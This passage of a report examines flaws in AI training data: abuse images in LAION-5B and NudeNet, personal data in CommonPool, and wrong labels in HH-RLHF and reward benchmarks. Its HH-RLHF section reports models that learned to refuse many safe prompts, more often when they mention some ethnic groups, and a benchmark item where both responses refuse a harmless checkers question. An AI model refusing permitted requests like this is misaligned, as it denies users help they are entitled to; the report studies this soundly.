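The confirmed images make up about one in 5.8 million of the collection, so earlier searchers who found nothing may still have looked quite carefully.

Thiel calls his total a significant undercount. The lists of known images are incomplete, the classifiers make mistakes, and about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. If the dead links had led to abuse images as often as the live ones, the true total would be about 43% higher. Thiel told Hendrix that the dead links might raise the total by 30% to 50%, and that his gut feeling was that the true total was two to five times what he had found. He also said he could not tell how many of the missing images had been online when developers downloaded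 the collection for training.

### Withdrawal and repair

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2023) said that it had zero tolerance for illegal content and had withdrawn the datasets as a precaution until it had made them safe. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European law required such content to be deleted immediately. LAION also asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

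LAION was unhappy that it learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. People who find a security flaw in software usually warn its makers privately first, and LAION argued that the same practice would have got the links offline sooner. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION, but his team had reported the links to the American and Canadian child protection bodies, which could try to have the pictures themselves taken down. LAION is probably right that an early warning would have shortened the time the dataset was available. But Thiel's work had started with a person who had failed to get anyone to act, and a private warning might also have failed.

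The repair took eight months. Neither LAION nor anyone else had to open a suspect link, thanks to an earlier precaution. In 2023, after a study had shown that attackers could swap the pictures behind old links, LAION had stored an exact fingerprint for every picture in LAION-5B. It could now compare these with lists from the Canadian centre, the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that finds and removes abuse images) and Thiel. In its account of the work, LAION (2024) gives these results:

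| Source of the list | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links, apparently because some pictures were on more than one list. The removed links include the 1,008 that Stanford's partners had confirmed.

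LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images known to its partners, and says this disproves claims of many thousands. LAION is right that many of these links must be dead, since child protection bodies try to get known images taken down. But exact fingerprints miss any copy that a website has resized or saved again, so the figure counts only the links LAION could match. Even Thiel's own list, drawn from the dataset, included 1,400 fingerprints that matched nothing in LAION's records, perhaps because the pictures had changed since LAION stored its fingerprints.

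In addition to using the lists, LAION removed links whose captions and classifier scores both looked suspicious, about 65 million in all, or 1.1% of the collection. It published the result on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. The stricter version also leaves out most of the pornography and is about 3% smaller than the original.

The larger purge also solved a problem that had worried Thiel. He had first hoped to clean the dataset, then realised that anyone could compare the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse images. Re-LAION-5B omits tens of millions of the old links, nearly all of which lead to other content. People who hold an old copy can use the new metadata to find and delete everything LAION removed, without downloading the collection again or learning which entries were illegal.

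### Children's personal photographs

During the repair, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch found children's personal photographs in LAION-5B. She sent LAION 399 links to pictures that could reveal private information about children, 41 in a first report and 358 in a second. None of the pictures was illegal. LAION says it could confirm private information in only some of them, but it removed every link on her list that it found in the dataset.

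Personal photographs of children are harder to remove from a dataset than known abuse images, which can be matched against lists kept by child protection bodies. No such list exists for family snapshots, so someone has to search for them and recognise what they show, as Han did. Her 399 links are only the ones she found, and don't show how many such photographs the collection contains. Removing a link also leaves the picture on its original website, where the next crawl can pick it up.

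According to PBS, Thiel had also questioned in his report whether developers should use any photographs of children, even harmless ones. Besides raising privacy concerns, training a model on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography may enable it to combine the two into sexual images of children.

### The case for open datasets and its critics

LAION argues that the affair supports open datasets. Because LAION had published its data, an outsider was able to find the fault and help fix it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so nobody outside can check it for illegal images or repeat the companies' experiments.

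Thiel agrees with much of this. He told Hendrix that he could do the study only because the data was public, that he expected other companies' models to have the same problem to varying degrees, and that their training data should be open to audits too. But he criticised how LAION had built the collection. Fortune (2023) quotes his impression that the builders were AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures. They had tried to filter out abuse images with CLIP and a list of keywords, some of which described legal concepts that an image model cannot recognise. He said they could have removed every known abuse image during the crawl if they had consulted a child protection organisation.

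LAION now says that current filters are not reliable enough on their own, and similarly recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web obtain lists of fingerprints from organisations like its partners. The best time to catch the images would have been before publication, since outside inspection afterwards comes too late for everyone who has already downloaded the data.

The remaining disagreement is about whether to publish a collection that its makers cannot clean. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre told 404 Media that people had blindly taken huge amounts of material and were now trying to patch something that should never have happened. In 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had asked whether an organisation should release such a dataset at all, but said that if the answer was no, only the largest companies could afford to build one. They praised LAION for letting outsiders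 see this kind of data and opposed withdrawing LAION-400M, partly because withdrawn datasets stay in use. They asked for a licence limiting it to research.

LAION only partly restricted Re-LAION-5B to research use. People who download it from Hugging Face must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research, and LAION strongly advises against industrial use. But the dataset's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use, so anyone who obtains a copy can cite the licence to disregard that advice.

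### Old copies and trained models

LAION had deleted its own copies but, as with the withdrawn face datasets, the maintainer could not delete other people's. Anyone who had only the links could delete them or switch to the new version. A laboratory that had also downloaded the pictures might have had abuse images on its drives, and Thiel said nobody was sure what the law required of such a laboratory.

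Trained models are harder to repair than the dataset. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers slightly for each picture, and deleting the picture's link from the dataset later does not reverse the adjustment. To be confident that they had removed the influence of the abuse images, developers would have to train a new model on the cleaned data and persuade people to stop using the old one.

The effect of those images on the models is uncertain. Thiel wrote that they probably had some influence, especially where the same picture appeared many times, which could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. But Thiel added that their presence does not prove a drastic effect, because a model can combine what it has learned about children and about adult pornography. Thiel did not compare a model trained on the original collection with one trained on a clean version, so the study cannot separate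 the two effects. Removing a few thousand links may therefore do little to prevent a new model from producing such images, though it is important for the victims that nobody uses the pictures. Removing ordinary pictures of children is not a complete solution either, because people can get around this safeguard, according to a 2026 study summarised in CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.

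Thiel was most concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version with few safeguards. Its developers had trained it on a broad part of LAION's data, including pictures that LAION had tagged as unsafe. Anyone could download it and train it further, and he estimated that people had made thousands of models from it. His report recommended that websites stop distributing any of these models that lacked safety measures. Stability AI replied that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the collection and that another company, Runway ML, had released version 1.5.

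Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, one day before LAION published the cleaned dataset. ABC News reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. That week, Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

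Runway's decision did not affect copies on other computers or the models that people had already made from version 1.5. In a case study published in November 2024, Thorn found that offenders still used models derived from version 1.5 more than any others to make abuse images (Partnership on AI, 2024). US regulators can go further when a company builds models on improperly obtained data. By the end of 2023, the Federal Trade Commission had forced companies in five cases to delete the models as well as the data. Such an order works only while the company holds the copies, and thousands of people already had Stable Diffusion 1.5.

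## Personal data and unsafe images in other image collections, 2025–2026

In April 2023, eight months before Stanford's report on LAION-5B, researchers published a successor to that dataset called DataComp CommonPool. It has 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, which made it 2.5 times the size of any similar dataset, according to LAION's *Announcing DataComp*. Like LAION-5B, CommonPool is a link index, and much of the two datasets' content overlaps.

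CommonPool's maintainers had acted on some of the earlier criticism. They discarded pictures and captions that their filters flagged as unsafe, and their download script blurs every face that a detection program found. They meant the dataset for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. By 2025 people had downloaded it and its smaller subsets more than 2.2 million times.

### Identity documents and CVs in CommonPool

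In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined how much personal information had got past these precautions. In April 2025 they downloaded CommonPool's smallest version, a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million pairs. That was too many to look through, so they used programs to pick out candidates. One read any text visible in the pictures. Another, Microsoft's Presidio, searched that text and the captions for names, card numbers and other personal details. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so the auditors counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

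In CommonPool, the auditors found images of passports, driving licences, birth certificates, US Social Security numbers, and credit cards with the owner's name and security code. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and some of the other documents were fakes used to illustrate offers of card numbers for sale. The auditors present the real documents as examples and do not estimate how many CommonPool contains. They also found a child's passport and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

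Some personal data was in the image files themselves, where cameras can record where a picture was taken. About 102,000 files in the sample had a location tag. The auditors examined 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the files with coordinates also contained someone's full name.

To find CVs, the auditors searched the text in the images for terms such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae". They could download 3,634 of the matching images, and 805 of those showed a legible CV or cover letter that was not obviously fake. The auditors confirmed that 168 of these described real people by finding a LinkedIn profile or news article with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title, city or graduation year. Most included contact details, and some also listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

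Since the sample is a random thousandth of CommonPool, 168 confirmed CVs imply about 168,000 in the full collection. Allowing for sampling error, Hong and colleagues put the number between 136,000 and 200,000, and they report the lower end as "at least 136,000". The true number is probably higher, because their tools worked mainly in English, they excluded anyone without a public profile, and they did not have time to check about 14,000 more candidates found by searching the captions.

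### Faces that the blurring missed

CommonPool's maintainers had tested their face detector, a free program called SCRFD, and reported that it caught 90.5% of faces. Amazon's commercial program, Rekognition, caught 93.8%. Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images from their sample and examined the 1,445 in which it found a face and SCRFD had not. Of these, 854 showed real human faces, 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 had no face.

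At a rate of 854 in 100,000, about 109 million images in CommonPool have human faces that the script leaves unblurred. The auditors' range is 100 to 119 million. This is an undercount because it leaves out faces that both programs missed and images in which SCRFD caught only some of the faces. The total is high because the collection is so large, not because SCRFD did unusually badly. Rekognition found faces in about 19,000 of the 100,000 images, and SCRFD missed every face in fewer than one in twenty of those.

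Most of the missed faces also covered less than 400 square pixels (20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise. Names matter more for privacy, and the auditors found one in the picture or caption for 52 of the 854. That would mean about 7 million such images in the full collection, but the estimate is rough because it is based on only 52 cases.

Blurring faces does little to protect people named in the captions. In a separate search, the auditors found 142 pairs that linked a full name to the person's race, religion or sexual orientation. In one example, with details changed to protect the person, a high school student had given a news site a photograph from a queer event to go with an interview. Users can also switch the blurring off. The maintainers publish the position of every face that SCRFD detected, and anyone can use those positions to extract the faces instead of blurring them.

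### Why deleting a picture does not recall it

Every link in CommonPool led to a picture when the maintainers built it, but by April 2025 the auditors could no longer open 21.4% of the links in the sample. About a third of these failures came from dead or broken links, and another 19% from websites refusing access. One site that supplied 0.4% of the collection, or about 50 million pictures, now shows visitors a login page. Its owners may have decided to make the pictures private, but people who downloaded CommonPool earlier may still have copies, and the index still lists the captions and addresses.

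Pictures also spread from one website to another. The auditors traced one person's military document, which showed a Social Security number, to a social media account in that person's name. CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have affected the dataset. Hugging Face, which hosts the index, offers a tool for finding and removing one's own data, but people will only think to use it if they suspect that they are in CommonPool.

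The maintainers had warned in their documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". They said the filters and blurring were meant to avoid making such data easier to find, and never promised to remove all of it. LAION-5B's builders had taken a harder line. When someone found their own medical records through that dataset and wanted them removed, one of the builders answered that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

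### Public on the web and public in law

Hong and colleagues, who include legal scholars, argue that dataset builders' common defence of scraping, that the data was already public, is weak. European data protection law covers personal data whether or not it is online, and anyone who processes it needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own.

The privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, but for material that is not from government records or the mass media, a company needs a reasonable basis to believe that the person lawfully made it public. A program that collects billions of pictures does not identify who uploaded each one or for what audience, so the auditors conclude that nobody using the resulting dataset could reasonably hold that belief.

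The auditors' argument is more convincing for a leaked document or a photograph that somebody else posted than for a CV that a job seeker posted publicly for strangers to read. The auditors concede that companies could claim the exemption for some news photographs and public posts. They also think California's law probably did not apply to the researchers who built CommonPool, because it covers only for-profit businesses, and that companies training models on the data face more legal risk. This is their reading of the statutes, not a court's. They want legislators to explicitly exclude indiscriminate scraping from the exemption, which suggests that the current wording is unclear.

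### Pregnancy ultrasounds

People usually post ultrasound pictures for friends and family, but the pictures may show the mother's name, the hospital and the date of the scan. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched for such pictures in LAION-400M, the older of LAION's two collections. They trained a classifier on 9,900 pictures they had gathered from the web, half of them pregnancy ultrasounds, and promised to delete these afterwards. The classifier flagged 1,364 images in LAION-400M, and 833 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and checked the rest by hand.

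Few of the 833 images were plain medical scans. The largest recognisable group, 120 images, showed expectant parents, often holding a scan. Another 67 were baby shower invitations, which tend to give a name, an address, a date and a phone number. Some of the images were probably stock photographs or advertisements for ultrasound machines, and these do not reveal anyone's pregnancy.

The team used programs to read the text in the images and Presidio to search it. They found at least one type of private detail in 191 of the images (22.9%), more than one type in 86, and all four types (a name, a place, a date or time, and a phone number) in 18. The paper's summary mentions "thousands" of private details, but its tables list 677, or 1,193 if duplicate images are counted separately.

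| Type of detail | Found in the 833 images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 228 | 62% | 35% |
| Place | 120 | 50% | 67% |
| Date or time | 299 | 70% | 60% |
| Phone number | 30 | 58% | 70% |

The precision and recall come from 200 images that two of the researchers read themselves. These figures suggest that the programs missed most of the names, with the true number closer to 400, and somewhat overcounted places. Correcting all four types this way still gives a total under 900.

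The number of ultrasounds in the collection is less certain. To check whether the classifier had missed any, Lohanimit and colleagues took a million images from LAION-400M and looked at the 1,872 that it had come closest to flagging. None was a pregnancy ultrasound. But the classifier had flagged only three or four images per million, so a check of one million could easily find none even if the classifier had missed as many ultrasounds as it found.

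### Abuse images in a dataset for detecting nudity

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornographic websites. Researchers use it to train programs that detect nudity, including tools for content moderation. It had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site that also carried MS-Celeb-1M. It stayed there for well over a year after Stanford researchers showed how to look for abuse images in such data.

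In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which had confirmed many of Stanford's matches, compared the NudeNet dataset with its records of known images and reviewed the results by hand. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the centre reported nearly 680 images that it knows or suspects to be CSAM or other abusive material of minors. More than 120 of them show victims who have been identified or are otherwise known to the centre. The centre did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so the dataset may contain more.

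That is about one image in a thousand, compared with one suspected entry in 1.8 million for LAION-5B. The collection is largely pornography, which makes a much higher rate unsurprising but also gave its makers and users more reason to check.

The centre also found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet, or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model.

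The centre investigated because of a tip from Mark Russo, an independent developer who was making an app to detect nudity on a user's own device. He believed NudeNet contained only images of adults and had unpacked it into his Google Drive to test the app. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google's automated checks found the illegal images and the company suspended his accounts. He lost his email and the services that ran his apps on 31 July, and Google rejected two appeals in which he explained where the images came from.

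Russo reported the dataset to the Canadian centre and its American counterpart. The Canadian centre sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, which took the data down. Google restored his account only after a journalist asked about it. The company told 404 Media that its review should have recognised the upload as "non-malicious". Researchers had been using the dataset for six years, and he is the only one known to have reported it to a body that then investigated.

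### Training image models on measured doses of unsafe pictures

None of these audits could measure how much a small number of bad images in the training data affects a model. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same image generator several times and changing only the data. Some of the team work at universities, and the lead researcher also works at Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

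The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned, AI-generated pictures. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, a category that includes nudity, sexual content, violence, hate, weapons and self-harm. The researchers trained one model on the original collection and one on a version without the flagged pictures. For two more, they duplicated flagged pictures to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures, and LlavaGuard classified the results.

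| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, harmless prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Raising the share of unsafe pictures in the training data from zero to 1.2% increased unsafe output by four percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A small share can therefore do disproportionate harm, but only when someone is trying to get unsafe pictures, since the rate on harmless prompts stayed at about 1% whatever the training data. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates, but the model trained on filtered data was the safest according to all three. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

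When 1.2% of the training data was unsafe, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe, and the model trained without those pictures still produced 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues call the first result a 17-fold amplification, which exaggerates the effect of the unsafe pictures. A stricter filter, which removed every picture that any of the four classifiers flagged, lowered the rate only to 13.6%. The most likely explanation is that a model can create an unsafe picture by combining things it learned separately from harmless ones, as Thiel had suggested about pictures of children and adult pornography.

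The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the team put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of one million instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. When a collection of one million had the original 1.2% unsafe share, the rate was 21.5%, close to that of the full collection. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so training on the smaller collection also repeated each unsafe picture more often. To test whether this repetition could explain the difference, the team trained a model with a 0.6% share for twice as long, and its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

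The researchers could not legally train or test a model on CSAM, and they say their results are not evidence about whether a model can produce illegal pictures. So the experiment cannot show how much the abuse images in LAION-5B contributed to what Stable Diffusion can generate. The smallest nonzero share they tried, 0.6%, is also more than 15,000 times the share of LAION-5B's links that LAION removed as suspected abuse images. Despite the paper's title, nobody has measured the effect of a share that small.

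## Human preference labels, 2022–2026

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is one of the best-known public collections of preference pairs. ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless", and "RLHF" for "reinforcement learning from human feedback".) It has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2024 more than 1,000 papers had cited HH-RLHF and developers had trained more than 200 models on it.

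Some of its labels are clearly wrong. In an example from *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. One response suggests trying to drive as a test, the other suggests a bus or an Uber, and the labeller preferred the first. Other pairs have no right answer. In an example from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of programme they want.

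Labeling a whippet as a bathtub is a mistake no matter who does it. But two careful people could choose differently between those questions about running, so an auditor who sees only the label can't tell whether the annotator was careless or preferred that question.

### How preference pairs train a model

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, r. The usual training method turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer response A to response B:

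P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more probable. The developers then have the chatbot write new responses, score them with the reward model, and train the chatbot towards the high-scoring ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

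Suppose that a share P of people would choose A over B, and that random mistakes flip a share η of the labels. The share of labels in favour of A is then:

P′ = (1 − η)P + η(1 − P)

If 80% of people prefer response A and 25% of the labels get flipped, the share of labels favouring A is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A still wins, but its lead in the reward model's scores falls from 1.39 to 0.62. Random mistakes therefore make a reward model less certain, and they reverse its preference only if they affect more than half of the labels. Mistakes that all favour the same kind of answer are more dangerous. If most labellers are persuaded by confident answers with invented facts, the reward model will learn to give invented facts a high score.

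### What the "harmless" part contains

Just over a quarter of HH-RLHF is about avoiding harm. For this part, Anthropic asked crowd workers, without defining harm for them, to provoke a model into harmful responses and pick the more harmful of two. The dataset labels the other response "chosen".

Chehbouni and her colleagues at McGill University and the research institute Mila in Montreal believed theirs was the first outside audit of a preference dataset. They read about 4,200 of the chosen conversations, a random 10% of the harmless part. In only 11.8% did the model decline a harmful request or explain the danger. In 44.5% the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

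Most of these labels may be correct, since the workers only had to compare two responses. But when both responses were bad, the dataset still presents the less bad one as the one to imitate. The dataset also gives every prompt equal weight, although the prompts vary enormously in seriousness. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. The auditors labelled each conversation only once, so another team might draw the line between "unhelpful" and "acceptable" somewhat differently.

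To see what a model learns from this material, Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three older models without previous safety training. They trained one version of each model on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded prompts mentioning any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested each version on dangerous prompts and on harmless ones that sound dangerous.

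| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmless part made the models refuse much more often, including on many safe prompts. The auditors counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so some of these were replies in which the model said it was sorry but did not understand. The models had learned to reply this way, much like the failed responses in the training data.

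Refusal rates also differed between groups. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset, and "old" and "young" in the helpful part, so the models may have learned to treat some identities as a sign of danger. The filtered data supports this explanation for two of the three models, but only weakly, because filtering also removed training examples and the filtered models refused fewer unsafe prompts too. Much larger models with other safety training may behave differently.

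Anthropic had mentioned a possible trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a limitation of its dataset. The auditors surveyed 100 prominent papers citing the work and found that half mentioned the trade-off, often as an unavoidable consequence of safety. The audit suggests that part of the trade-off comes from training on failed responses.

### Why estimates for HH-RLHF range from 2% to 39%

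Wang, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their scores. On about 25% of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the response that the person had rejected, even though the models had been trained on those labels. The labels that the scores contradicted most strongly look like mistakes. In the validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 pairs where the scores contradicted it most, compared with 96% of the 500 where they supported it most. Where the two responses had nearly equal scores, GPT-4 agreed with the label 54% of the time, close to chance.

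For *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) wanted a cleaner version of HH-RLHF on which to test a cheaper way to collect labels. They trained a reward model on the original labels and flipped the 25% that conflicted with its scores. A chatbot trained on the modified labels beat the version it started from in 55.7% of comparisons, against 51.0% for one trained on the originals, with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

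The improvement shows that flipping helped on balance, but not that all 25% of the labels were wrong, because flipping also makes a dataset more uniform by replacing minority choices with the majority's. Claude was instructed to give the ranking that most people would give, so the test favoured a chatbot that had learned majority taste.

The highest estimate comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They checked five preference datasets with Cleanlab, the confident learning software that auditors had earlier used on ImageNet. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, or 39%. There are exactly twice as many items as training pairs, so the team apparently split each pair and had the software judge each response alone, as good or bad.

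That would explain much of the difference. A harmful response gets the label "good" if a worker chose it over something worse, and a program that sees it alone can reasonably flag that label as wrong. The results for the other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged only 1.4% to 6.1% of items in three datasets that rate each response on a scale, including UltraFeedback, a large collection rated by GPT-4. In Stanford Human Preferences, which like HH-RLHF consists of comparisons, it flagged 48%, about as many as a program would dispute if it could not predict the labels at all. A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are right either, since an AI labeller that always makes the same mistake is easy to predict.

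Song and colleagues at Google used a narrower definition of error in their July 2026 audit. For each pair of responses, their program found 15 pairs from similar conversations. A language model then predicted which response the person had chosen, first without help and then after seeing one of the similar pairs with its label. The program flagged a pair if the prediction changed unusually much in either direction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and decided whether either label was objectively wrong. The researchers instructed it to leave matters of taste alone.

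In the test set, the program flagged 450 pairs, and Gemini faulted 31.5% of them. Gemini also found about 50 errors in the similar pairs, which brought the total to 191, or 2.2% of the test set. That percentage counts only errors found in a small, suspicious part of the data. Gemini also faulted 18.4% of randomly chosen test pairs, which is a better guide to the error rate.

| Method | What it counted | Share |
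|---|---|---|
| Ten reward models (2024) | Training pairs on which they preferred the rejected response | about 25% |
| One reward model (2025) | Training pairs on which it preferred the rejected response | 25% |
| Cleanlab (2026) | Items flagged, apparently single responses | 39% |
| Gemini, random training pairs (2026) | Labels judged objectively wrong | 15% |
| Gemini, random test pairs (2026) | Labels judged objectively wrong | 18% |
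| Gemini, after flagging 450 test pairs (2026) | Confirmed errors as a share of the whole test set | 2.2% |

### Whether AI judges can settle the matter

Song and colleagues also gave the flagged test pairs to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. All three judges agreed on only 48% of the pairs. The strictest reported a contradiction in 38% and the most lenient in 25%. At those rates, three judges answering at random would all agree about a third of the time, so 48% is modestly better than chance. At least two judges confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed 38. Gemini was more consistent with itself, repeating its verdict on 90 of 99 training pairs it judged twice.

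In a further check, three other AI models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed and 87% to 95% of those that all three judges had confirmed. This check is not fully independent, because the three models also disagreed with the human label on 53% to 61% of the flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared. The program had selected pairs on which a language model flagged the human choice as odd, and other language models tend to flag the same choices. Song and colleagues acknowledge that shared tendencies among AI models may explain part of the agreement.

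The experiment by Xu and colleagues gives another reason for caution about replacing human labels with an AI's. They had GPT-4o label all the HH-RLHF pairs from scratch and trained a chatbot on the result. It won 49.2% of its comparisons, while a chatbot trained on the original human labels won 51.0%. The gap is small enough to be chance, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the AI labels brought no benefit.

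Repairing only the labels that an AI judge had flagged helped a little. Song's team flipped 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs in the training set, then retrained a model with DPO. Its accuracy on the original test labels rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, but a second run with the same repairs reached only 68.55%.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate

Reward models may still be useful when 15% or 25% of their training labels are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and trained reward models of several sizes on the results. They report that performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels had been flipped.

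The flip formula explains why. When 30% of labels flip, an 80% preference becomes 62%, so the same response is still preferred. The usual accuracy measure depends only on which response gets the higher score, so it doesn't reflect the loss of confidence. Shen and colleagues saw that loss in the models' probabilities, which moved closer to 50% with every increase in noise.

HH-RLHF was less robust than this summary suggests. With 30% of its labels flipped, the four models kept 79% to 93% of their best accuracy, compared with 93% to 95% for UltraFeedback. If the worst-affected model normally scored about 70%, as models trained on this dataset often do, it would have fallen to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models' confidence also fell faster on HH-RLHF than on some of the other datasets, and Shen and colleagues take this as a hint that its labels were noisier to begin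 with. If 25% of the labels were already wrong, randomly flipping 30% would bring the share of wrong labels to 40%.

The experiment also covers only random flips. Real mistakes cluster on certain subjects and kinds of response, where they can form a majority. Wang, Zheng and their colleagues found signs of this when they trained a reward model only on the 10% of pairs whose labels conflicted most with their ten models' predictions. It did worse than random guessing on the validation set, which means these labels consistently ran opposite to the rest. Flipping the labels produced a useful reward model.

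### Wrong labels in the tests for reward models

Developers compare reward models on benchmarks whose items are either preference pairs or sets of one good response and several bad ones. A reward model gets credit for an item when it gives the highest score to the response labelled best. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in four such benchmarks and in three multiple-choice benchmarks of mathematics and science. Both work at the AI company Writer. Land also helped make RewardBench 2, so the audit of that benchmark is only partly an outside one.

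Land and Bikel gave the questions to 114 models and used item response theory, a method used to design school and university exams, to estimate each model's ability and how answers to each question vary with ability. On a correctly labelled question, stronger models agree with the label more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel flagged the questions on which stronger models agreed with the label less often.

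| Benchmark | Items analysed | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% |
| Three multiple-choice benchmarks | 6,322 | 32 | 0.5% |

The preference benchmarks were flagged at more than ten times the rate of the multiple-choice ones. Given arguments from models on both sides, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, it classified as mislabelled 95% of those it did not classify as subjective. Land and Bikel checked the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes classified a label as correct when "subjective" would have been fairer.

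Many of the faults come from rules that produced labels automatically. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a GPT-4o response with a copy into which a model inserted factual errors, and labels the copy as rejected. In the hardest version, the correct response is very short and the faulty one is long and detailed, and 32% of the chat questions were flagged. Some of these labels may be right, since AI models often favor long answers and the stronger ones may do so too.

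Other labels are indefensible. In one RewardBench item about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred answer says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. A few items have no good response. In one, a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, and both responses mistake this for a question about domestic violence and refuse to help.

Builders also copied errors from earlier datasets. JudgeBench takes some of its labels from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and RewardBench reuses human preferences collected for two older benchmarks. A wrong label can spread this way through several benchmarks without anyone checking it again.

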